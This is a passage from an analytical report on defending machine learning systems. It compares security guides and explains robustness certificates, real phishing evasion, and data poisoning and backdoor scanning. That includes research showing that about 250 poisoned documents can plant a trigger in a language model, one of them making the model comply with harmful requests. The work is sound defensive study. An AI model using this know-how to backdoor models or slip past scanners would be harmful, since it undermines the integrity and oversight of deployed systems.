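The agreement between the guides is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the guides are not independent. Seven of the nine people who wrote the Cyber AI Profile draft worked at MITRE. One of them, Marissa Dotter, also co-wrote MITRE's account of the latest work on ATLAS. Alt and colleagues cite an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy and another OWASP guide. When several of these documents recommend the same measure, they may all be repeating one judgement.

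### Links, rankings and an "almost-certain" tag

For the most part, the guides tell system owners which measures address a given threat, but not which of those measures matter most or how well they work.

| Guide | Links threats to measures one by one? | Ranks anything? | States how well measures work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS mitigations | Yes, by technique | Grades the evidence for attacks, not for mitigations | No rating; limits for some entries |
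| BSI guide | Yes, in a cross-reference table | Separates "should" from "can" | No rating; limits for some entries |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Gives advice for each threat | IsecT mentions no ranking | IsecT mentions no figures |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Groups principles by phase | IDM mentions no ranking | IDM mentions no figures |
| Cyber AI Profile, draft | Starts from security outcomes | Sets priorities among outcomes | Not among its stated aims |

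In the BSI table, a cross means that a countermeasure reduces either the likelihood of a risk or the damage it does, but the table doesn't show which. The row for hidden flaws planted in training data has seven crosses, and the row for wrong responses to unusual inputs, whether accidental or deliberate, has nine. These counts don't show that language models are better protected against unusual inputs, because nine weak measures may do less than one strong one. Alt and colleagues caution that the table is incomplete and that some assignments are open to interpretation.

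Their use of "should" and "can" comes closer to a ranking. "Should" means that they strongly advise the measure or something comparable, and "can" marks an optional addition. They don't tie the choice of word to a scale of evidence, but they do describe the weaknesses of some measures. For example, they report that tools for detecting machine-written text have low detection rates on short or slightly altered passages, and they advise against basing a final decision on the result.

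MITRE ATLAS calls an attack technique "demonstrated" when it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" when a real attacker has used it in an incident. It has no such grade for mitigations, so a defender can look up whether a technique has been used in a real attack, but not whether a mitigation has ever stopped it.

One machine-readable copy of ATLAS seems to fill this gap. Users of MISP, an open-source platform for sharing information about threats, can load the ATLAS mitigations with their links to techniques. In this copy, limiting queries has ten links and cleaning training data has three. Every link has the type "mitigates" and the likelihood tag "almost-certain".

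*Automation and Estimative Language in Information Exchange* (Dulaunoy, 2017) describes the vocabulary that the tag comes from. The vocabulary follows a US intelligence directive on how analysts should express the likelihood of an event and their confidence in a judgement. In it, "very likely" means 80 to 95%, so "almost-certain" should mean a higher probability. A reader who sees the tag next to "Sanitize Training Data" could easily conclude that cleaning the data almost certainly prevents poisoning.

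MISP's conversion script attaches the same tag to every relation it imports, except those that connect a sub-technique to its parent. No analyst weighed the individual links, so the tag doesn't show whether a mitigation works. CTID's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) makes a much weaker claim than the tag implies, describing new ATLAS mitigations as measures that "can help minimize or prevent harms".

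The default could still cause trouble because Dulaunoy designed the vocabulary for software as well as people. Each term can have a number attached, and a program can act when that number passes a threshold. A risk tool that applied the tag as written would treat every mitigation in the file as close to perfect.

### Cost, interactions and divided duties

The recommendations on evasion and poisoning include little about the drawbacks of the controls. MITRE recommends ensembles without discussing the expense of building and running several models. It discusses drawbacks most clearly for a different control, human approval of an AI agent's actions. It acknowledges that extra approvals slow the work down, and suggests matching the amount of oversight to the consequences of the task. Alt and colleagues write more generally that some residual risks come from the nature of the models, and that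 nobody can fully remove them without limiting what the models can do.

Interactions between measures get slightly more attention. ISO/IEC 27090 is the only one of these guides with a main clause on the subject, which IsecT lists as "Mitigations and their interactions with threats and other applied mitigations". MITRE covers a few interactions for generative systems. It says that written instructions to a model work best alongside filters on its inputs and outputs, and that fine-tuning a model can undo its earlier safety training. The ATLAS entries on hardening a classifier and cleaning its training data contain nothing similar, although the two measures could plausibly conflict. A filter that discards unusual résumés as suspicious might also discard the examples the screener needs to treat unusual but honest applicants correctly.

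The guides also differ on disclosure. MITRE advises organisations to limit the public release of details about their data, algorithms and model architectures, since attackers can use them. Alt and colleagues want buyers to ask what data a model learned from, how the developer tested it and which risks remain, and want developers to provide enough information for an informed choice. An owner who follows only one of these guides would miss either the risk of disclosure or the need for it. A supplier can follow both by giving customers the details in confidence.

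Alt and colleagues mark each countermeasure with letters showing whether developers, operators or users are responsible for it, whereas MITRE's ATLAS mitigations have no field for the responsible party. They assign protecting the integrity of training data to developers alone, and increasing robustness to developers and operators. Where a countermeasure has two letters, the parties still have to decide who does which part, much as SAFE-AI leaves the assessment team to decide how to divide hybrid controls.

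Alt and colleagues' definition of "developer" is also a problem, because it includes anyone who fine-tunes a language model or configures it for a particular use, even through written instructions. A company that sets up the email assistant on a supplier's model would count as a developer and nominally share responsibility for training data it has never seen. It could do little more than question the supplier and judge whether the base model is trustworthy. According to IDM, the ETSI standard addresses vendors, integrators and operators, so it at least distinguishes the company that makes a model from the one that builds it into a product.

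### Scoring the risk for one system

In *FRAME*, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) try to provide the ranking that the guides lack. Their tool is for owners who know their system well but have no training in adversarial machine learning.

The owner chooses a threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire in three parts. The first part covers the model's task, data and architecture. In the second, the owner rates conditions that affect whether the chosen actor could carry out an attack, such as how easily the actor could manipulate the model's inputs. The third covers the harm from wrong outputs, leaks or wasted computing power. Answers in the second and third parts are on a scale from zero to one. ChatGPT rewords the questions to fit the system, so the owner of the screener would read about résumés and applicants.

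The software carries out the remaining steps automatically. It uses a mapping, refined by the researchers with expert advice, that links each attack to the conditions it needs and the properties it violates. It then searches a data set of published experiments for cases that resemble the owner's system and uses them to estimate the attack's success rate. Finally, it combines feasibility, harm and success rate into a score for each attack and gives the owner a ranked list. If the threat actor were an applicant, manipulating inputs would rate as easy and replacing the model's parameters as very hard.

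Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six real applications, including an email security system and a tool that scores customer feedback for online shops. They report "exceptional accuracy" and close agreement with experts. Comparing the tool with experts is a reasonable test of whether it can stand in for one, which would be useful to a firm that doesn't employ any. It can't show that a system will face the attacks ranked highest, because the experts could be wrong in the same way. The success rates also come from academic experiments, and even those the software picks as the closest matches may have been run under different conditions from those of a working system.

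FRAME ranks attacks, not the controls an owner has to choose between. To estimate the effect of a new filter, an owner could lower the value for how easily outsiders can manipulate inputs and see how far the score falls. But the owner would have to guess how much to lower the value, because the guides don't supply a figure for how well the filter works.

Owners can test their controls by attacking their own systems. Cunningham and Dotter report that their project wrote guidance and playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and plans to release the code. Such a test measures how well a control works where it will be used, but only against the attacks in the playbook.

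### The people who have to choose

Because the guides contain so little on effectiveness, the choice of controls depends heavily on the judgement of the people who run a system. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) looks at how professionals and students see the subject.

On the industry side, 12 professionals in security or machine learning completed a ten-minute online survey. The researchers recruited them at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through their university's alumni network. They tested whether education or work experience in security, machine learning or privacy was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, using Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples. Both education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security were associated with concern. Neither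 education (p = 0.101) nor work experience (p = 0.056) in machine learning was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. For privacy, the two p-values are 0.06 and 0.001, but the paper's table and text appear to disagree about which is for education and which is for work experience.

These results are fragile. With six tests on the same 12 people, a common correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.008, and only one of the privacy figures would pass. The difference between 0.035 for security work and 0.056 for machine learning work is far too small to show that one background matters and the other doesn't.

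For the academic side, Kakkad and colleagues built two "capture the flag" challenges, a kind of security puzzle, about poisoning training data. They surveyed undergraduate and graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University and concluded that the format raises interest in such attacks. The professionals answered questions about their concerns, while the students tried out a teaching method, so the study gives little basis for comparing the two groups.

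Kakkad and colleagues cite two larger interview studies that more firmly support the idea that people who build models often know little about attacks on them. One covered 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure such systems. The other, with 72 participants, found that practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because they put functionality first.

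## What protects a classifier against misleading inputs, and how much is guaranteed?

The guides recommend adversarial training, certified models and detectors against evasion, but they don't give figures for how well these work. Research papers do give figures, and most of them study image classifiers because the difference between two images is easy to measure. In a typical experiment, researchers alter a photograph so slightly that a person still sees the same object, but the classifier gives it a different label.

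Researchers have proposed many defences against misleading inputs, but stronger attacks have defeated a large share of them. These include defensive distillation, which MITRE still lists as a way to harden a model. Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have held up so far: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. The three differ a good deal in what a model's owner can claim after applying them.

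### How papers measure robustness

A claim of robustness should specify how changes to an input are measured and how large a change it covers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is stored as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. Under the measure called ℓ∞, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single number. Under ℓ2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a big change to a few numbers can count the same as a tiny change to many. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 4/255 under ℓ∞ lets an attacker change every number by up to four of the original brightness levels.

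Robust accuracy at a given limit is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly both unaltered and after any alteration within that limit. Nobody can try every alteration, so papers report a substitute. Some run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly, which can overstate robust accuracy because a better attack might have succeeded. Others count only the images for which they can prove that the label stays correct under every alteration within the limit. This figure, called certified accuracy, can understate robust accuracy because a proof may fail even when no attack would succeed.

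### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for altered versions of the training examples that the current model gets wrong, then train it on them with the correct labels. They repeat the search throughout training because the inputs the model gets wrong change as its parameters change. Vassilev and colleagues report that stronger attacks during training produce a more resilient model, but that the search takes a lot of computation and the finished model is usually less accurate on unaltered inputs.

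Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when a classifier's robustness has only been tested against attacks, one typically can't tell whether a given prediction is truly robust. A tester can say only that a specific attack failed to change it.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls adversarial training the only empirical defence that has "stood the test of time". That is a reason to prefer it to a newer defence, but its record concerns particular kinds of alteration. Tramèr also cites earlier work showing that increasing robustness to one kind can reduce robustness to another, so an owner needs to know which alterations the developers trained against.

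### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no input within the limit changes the trained network's label. An exact verifier either proves this or establishes that some input does change the label. Reluplex, an early exact verifier, uses a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints. Many networks are built from units that either pass a signal on or output zero, and in the worst case each unit that could do either doubles the number of cases to check. As of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, nobody had shown an exact method working on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the outputs of individual units). Even at that size, developers had to train the network in a way that limited what it could learn.

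A conservative verifier is faster but sometimes inconclusive. One common type starts from the whole set of allowed inputs and works through the network layer by layer, computing a region certain to contain every value the layer could produce. If the final region lies entirely within one label, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier can't tell whether the network is unsafe or the region was too large. For example, suppose a network copies an input between −1 and 1 into two units and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks the two units separately will compute a range of −2 to 2.

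A successful proof supports the strongest claim of the three defences, that no alteration within the limit changes this network's label for this input. The proof doesn't rely on sampling, and a cleverer attacker can't overturn it. Later systems such as DeepPoly and ReluVal extended the approach to larger networks, but Vassilev and colleagues still list poor scaling, heavy computation and a restricted set of supported operations as its limits. The approach suits a small model, such as one that predicts equipment failures from a few dozen sensor values, much better than a large image or language model.

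### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Randomized smoothing can be used on large networks because it needs no knowledge of their internals. The owner makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and runs them all through an ordinary network, the base classifier. The "smoothed" classifier's answer is the label that the base classifier is most likely to give under this noise. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), with the same standard deviation σ for every number in the image. It is much larger than the alterations it protects against, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that it drowns them out.

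Their theorem turns the vote into a guarantee. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Then no alteration with an ℓ2 length below R can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A probability of 0.5 gives 0, a probability of 0.9 gives about 1.28, and a probability of 0.1 gives about −1.28.

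If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the difference between the two positions is about 2.56, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives R of about 0.64. The radius would rise to about 1.16 if 99% of the noisy copies got the winning label instead of 90%, and fall to about 0.13 if 60% did.

The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. Altering an image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all the classifiers that give the winning label to 90% of the original cloud, the one that gives it to the fewest copies after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The centre of the cloud lies 1.28 standard deviations inside that boundary, so the shift must reach 1.28 × 0.5, or 0.64, before half the copies fall on the wrong side. Any other classifier with the same 90% does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues show that the guarantee is tight, meaning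 that someone who knows only the two probabilities can't certify a larger radius, because the worst classifier fails just beyond this one.

A radius of 0.64 is so small that, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each number by about 0.42 of a brightness level, less than an ordinary image file can record. An attacker could instead concentrate the change, moving one number by about 163 levels or roughly a sixth of the numbers by one level each. Moving every number by four levels, a common limit in experiments that use ℓ∞, produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, more than nine times the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't apply.

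### Conditions on the certificate

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. A company that certifies the smoothed version but then runs the base network alone, because one pass takes less computation than hundreds, has no guarantee.

The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network. The owner estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. If 90,000 out of 100,000 noisy copies got the winning label, the bound at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.897, and the radius in the example would shrink slightly to 0.63. Cohen and colleagues mostly worked at that confidence level, which allows a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false. Anyone issuing 10,000 such certificates should allow for about ten false ones.

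Certifying a large radius requires a very large sample of noisy copies. A radius of four times σ at this confidence would take about 100,000 copies, even if they all got the same label. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, took 110 seconds with that many copies. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

The procedure abstains when the vote is too close. On ordinary ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain far more often. Cohen and colleagues warn that an alteration slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the vote close enough to a tie that the system abstains, even though the certificate holds. The attacker still can't obtain a false label this way, but can create work for whoever handles the abstentions. In NIST's terms, this defence against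 integrity violations still allows an availability violation.

Each certificate covers one input, and some inputs get none. A certificate also covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a photograph of a wolf for a dog, it may well certify "dog" for every input within a distance of 0.64. Certified accuracy leaves out such mistakes, but the owner of a running system sees the certificate without knowing the correct answer.

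The guarantee does not cover changes outside the ball, the set of images within distance R of the original. Rotating a photograph or replacing its background usually moves it far outside the ball, even if the change looks harmless. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes, including ones that extend further in some directions than in others, and a series of results showing the limits of smoothing.

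### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius on ImageNet, with these results in 2019:

| Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified radius (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise makes larger radii possible, but it also hides the details that distinguish one object from another. Raising the noise from the lowest level to the highest reduced ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points.

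On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Tramèr puts the best robust accuracy from adversarial training at about 79% for changes of up to 4/255 under ℓ∞, without extra training data. The best certified classifier he cites reached 39% at the same limit. These are different models, so the figures aren't upper and lower bounds on the robustness of either one. They do show that in 2021 the share of images on which testers found no successful attack was much higher than the share for which they could prove that none existed.

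All these figures are now out of date. Vassilev and colleagues describe later work that puts a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise, in front of a standard high-accuracy classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to learn to read noisy images. In their 2025 edition, they give no overall percentage for robust or certified accuracy, and they still describe building a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem. A figure for 2026 would have to come from a maintained benchmark such as RobustBench, and would mean little unless reported with the data set, the distance measure and the limit.

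The trade-off between robustness and accuracy may be avoidable, although Vassilev and colleagues call it "inherent". Tramèr cites a formal proof of the trade-off for certain tasks, but notes that researchers usually take human eyesight as evidence that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Some evidence suggests that data is the main constraint. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images used for training, so the losses occur on new images. Whatever the cause, an owner choosing among today's methods still faces the trade-off. Vassilev and colleagues report a similar trade-off between robustness and guarantees of fairness, which the owner of a résumé screener would need to examine before hardening it.

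### Detecting misleading inputs instead

MITRE's list also includes detectors, which reject manipulated inputs. Tramèr proves that, if computing cost is ignored, this is not much easier than labelling them correctly, because any detector that withstands changes up to a given size can be converted into a classifier that withstands changes up to half that size.

His argument starts from a robust detector with limit ε. It labels an original image correctly, and for every altered version within ε it either gives the right label or rejects the image. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, so the detector can't succeed by rejecting everything. From this detector he builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to ε/2:

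1. Run the detector on the image received. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for any image that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

Suppose an attacker has altered the original image by at most ε/2. The search will succeed, because the original is within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, and so within ε of the original. The detector is robust up to distance ε and has accepted the image found, so its label is correct. The same idea applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

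The second step is a search that is generally intractable for a neural network, so the classifier is fully specified but nobody can run it in practice. Vassilev and colleagues omit this limitation when they report that detection is "as difficult as building a defense". Tramèr says he doesn't know whether unlimited computing would make robust classification easier. He suspects it wouldn't, because the evidence suggests that data is the limit, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did.

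The theorem is most useful for checking published claims. Tramèr worked out what the results of 14 detectors implied about classification. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than any known at the time. One detector on CIFAR-10 claimed 75% robust accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. Either the designers had made a large, unreported advance in classification, or their tests were too weak. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Results for certified methods, which are backed by proofs, fit the theorem closely. One certified detector has 37% accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier has 39% at 4/255.

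*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares a defender who publishes a fixed model with one who can compute further after seeing the attacker's input. It constructs a generative task, in which an input can have many valid answers, where the second defender withstands attackers that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The extra computing is modest, growing roughly with the square root of that budget. Tramèr's impractical classifier also does its extra computing after the input arrives, so this theoretical result is a reason not to assume that such computing never helps.

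This result doesn't show that the 12 detectors are secure, because Gluch and colleagues built their task for the proof and rely on several cryptographic assumptions. For classification, they prove that any learnable task has either a single attack that defeats every defender that has about the square root of the attacker's resources, or a defence that withstands every attacker that has about the square root of the defender's. The defence also succeeds if it flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. The owner of a particular classifier can't learn from the theorem which of the two cases applies.

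### What attackers did to a phishing detector

These defences assume an attacker who makes small, well-chosen changes, often using the model's gradients, which show how each part of the input affects the output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for such attackers outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by this kind of attack. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to recognise phishing pages, fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. The company's analysts review pages that the detector cannot classify confidently.

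Vassilev and colleagues report that the detector marked 4,600 pages as uncertain, and that the researchers identified 100 of them as adversarial. The attackers had made simple changes to images, such as cropping, masking or blurring, rather than using optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues remark that such techniques have been known for decades.

The study shows what some attackers did but not how common it was, though its 100 pages can be mistaken for a rate of about 2%. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues give a different total, about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 alone. They add that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and that they examined only a small subset of the rest.

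The sample is also a poor place to look for successfully optimised attacks, because it consists of pages the detector was uncertain about, which lie close to its boundary between phishing and legitimate. An attacker who had optimised a page successfully might have pushed it well across that boundary, so that the detector confidently passed it and no analyst ever saw it. In their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues write that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

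Other evidence also suggests that attackers use simple methods, although some of it has the same weakness. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) found attackers using relatively simple strategies. It used 451,000 real phishing sites and included a manual analysis of 6,000 detection failures. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up images or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes. Deepfakes take some technology, but they imitate a person and require no knowledge of the model's parameters.

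For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new data. It says such attacks would be hard because outsiders can't see the model or query it freely, and because the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them at will.

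The effort an attack takes probably explains much of the pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, but a criminal may care more about the days spent.

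A phishing page also has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* with 470 participants, who each judged 15 screenshots. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages among the legitimate ones, and the other half saw altered phishing pages. Some of the altered pages were made in the laboratory, and others were real attackers' pages from the 100 that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. Participants spotted the real attackers' altered pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages, so evading the detector made those pages less convincing to people. But three of the four laboratory alterations fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did. Participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than they would be at home.

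Participants noticed added typing errors but tended to overlook a replaced background, which changes far more of the image. Distance in pixel values is therefore a poor guide to what a person will notice, and an attacker who wants to stay inconspicuous has no particular reason to keep changes within the distance a certificate covers.

### What a certificate is worth against such attackers

Suppose the company had used a smoothed classifier in its phishing detector. If an attacker blurred a logo and the classifier labeled the page legitimate, the owner would receive a certificate that no further change of length less than 0.64 would alter that label. The certificate would be true, but it would not stop the theft, because it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

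Critics of this research have made the broader point for years. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks for defences that start from a realistic model of the attacker, ideally based on actual attacks against a real system. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the standard test, which counts correctly classified altered images, applies to deployed systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) goes further, reviewing supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, and arguing that many carry limited risk, for instance because the attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants or because academics carried it out without malice. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, supports part of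 this criticism. It found that research often assumes attackers have access to information that they rarely have in practice. But it also found that all six attack types it examined apply to systems in use, which is a reason not to dismiss them.

A certificate still guarantees, at its stated confidence, that no attacker can change the classifier's answer by altering the input within the certified radius. This holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters, unlimited time and an unpublished method. Few other controls offer such a guarantee. The certificate also covers accidental changes within that radius, such as slight sensor noise. Attackers who don't use optimised attacks now may start to. If they choose the easiest method that works, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, then blocking the simple methods makes the elaborate ones more attractive.

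How useful this guarantee is depends on whether small numerical changes are a plausible threat to the system. For a model that reads industrial sensors, an engineer may be able to work out how far an intruder could shift a reading without setting off other alarms, then check whether the certified radius covers that shift. For the résumé screener, there is no obvious number to compare with the radius. Text is made of separate words, so Gaussian noise can't be added directly to a sentence, and two résumés can have the same meaning with hardly a word in common. The screener's owner would first have to define which rewordings should leave the score unchanged, and a certificate could cover only those.

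Cheaper, less complete measures may be more useful to many owners. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. They describe Facebook's spam detection as four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and few events reach the deep learning in the last layer. The system also delays its verdict, so spammers get little feedback on what worked.

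## What protects training data and models from tampering, copying and leaks?

Adversarial training and certificates against misleading inputs assume that nobody has tampered with the training data or the model. A smoothed classifier with a backdoor would still issue valid certificates. Tampering is usually harder than evasion because the attacker needs some influence over training, but Vassilev and colleagues list several documented cases. Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day of its release in 2016 because users had corrupted what it learned. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make the service misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them, as the résumé screener does.

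### Cleaning the training data

Data sanitisation means finding and removing poisoned examples before training. An early method for spam filters measured accuracy with and without each example, and dropped any example that made the filter worse. Other methods look for outliers, or group similar examples in the hope that the poisoned ones will form their own cluster.

The accuracy test assumes that the owner has trustworthy examples to measure accuracy on, and that a single poisoned example noticeably lowers accuracy. It suits attacks that ruin a model for everyone, but an owner would often notice those anyway from the drop in accuracy. The test is likely to miss a backdoor, which leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

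Outlier detection and clustering rely on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that sanitisation works better when attackers control a fairly large share of the data than when they poison only a little of it. Two methods that had worked on image classifiers failed to protect malware classifiers from attackers who supplied files but couldn't choose the labels. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server. The server can discard suspicious updates, but determined attackers can shape theirs to pass the check.

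All these methods share a more basic limit. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. If the company hired every past applicant who mentioned a certain course, the data alone can't show whether the course is a sign of skill or a trigger that someone planted. The researchers who showed this also built a working detector by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, so it could miss a weaker one.

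After a model gets an input wrong, its owners can also use "poison forensics" to trace the error back to the training examples responsible. This works only if they have kept the training data, and it is most useful if they also know where each example came from.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Some defences rely on an assumption about how much of the training data is poisoned. The designers of one intrusion detection system assumed that attackers controlled less than 2% of the training examples. Assumptions like this used to seem safe for large language models, because even 0.1% of the training text is far more than most attackers could write.

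*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether poisoning depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

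The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model one narrow behaviour, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack didn't succeed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

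Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In another, they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters (trained it further on a smaller data set to shape its behaviour) to add a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

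250 documents is not a general threshold, because a more complicated behaviour may need more and the largest model in the study is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training later. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Even so, the result is a strong argument against stating a control only as a percentage of the data. If a developer let unvetted sources supply up to 0.1% of the training text, they could contribute 260 million tokens to the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. That is enough for about 155,000 documents of the average length in the study, or roughly 600 times as many as the attack needed. A limit on the number of documents from each contributor would be easier to compare with the result, although one attacker might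 pose as many contributors.

Random inspection does better in one respect, because a 1% sample of the documents has about a 92% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned ones, however large the data set is. But 1% of the text for the largest model is 2.6 billion tokens, and the inspector has to recognise a poisoned document. Documents containing gibberish are easy to notice, but those that teach another behaviour may not be.

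### Voting among separately trained models

An owner can limit the damage from poisoned examples without having to find them, by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each part, and having the models vote on every new input. One version, Deep Partition Aggregation, comes with a certificate, meaning a provable guarantee. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so adding or removing one example changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

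Suppose the owner of the spam filter trains 50 models, and 40 of them label a message spam while 10 label it legitimate. Each poisoned example can change at most one model's vote, which narrows the 30-vote gap by at most two. After 14 such examples, "spam" still leads by at least two votes, but 15 could produce a tie. The owner can therefore guarantee that adding or removing up to 14 examples, whatever they contained, would not have changed this answer. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition. The guarantee also requires training to be repeatable, so that the same part of the data always produces the same model.

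The owner doesn't need to know what poisoned data looks like, which is the main advantage over sanitisation. But the certificate assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples, so it would not have helped against the millions of emails attackers sent to Gmail. It applies to one answer at a time and, like randomized smoothing, does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

Each of the 50 models learns from only a fiftieth of the data, so it will usually be less accurate than a model trained on all of it. To withstand 250 added documents, the winning label would need a lead of at least 501 votes, which would require at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. That might be possible for a simple classifier with millions of examples, but it is not a realistic way to build a large language model, which in any case writes text instead of choosing from a short list of labels.

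### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

Many organisations use a model that someone else trained and can examine only the model, not its training data. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop scanners for this situation. NIST and other test teams produced sets of clean and backdoored models, kept the test models secret, and ran the research teams' detectors on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

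Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. It depends on a backdoor leaving a measurable trace, and it works best when the defender has similar models, known to be clean or backdoored, to learn that trace from. It is fast and performs well on small models, but in large ones the trace is too faint to stand out.

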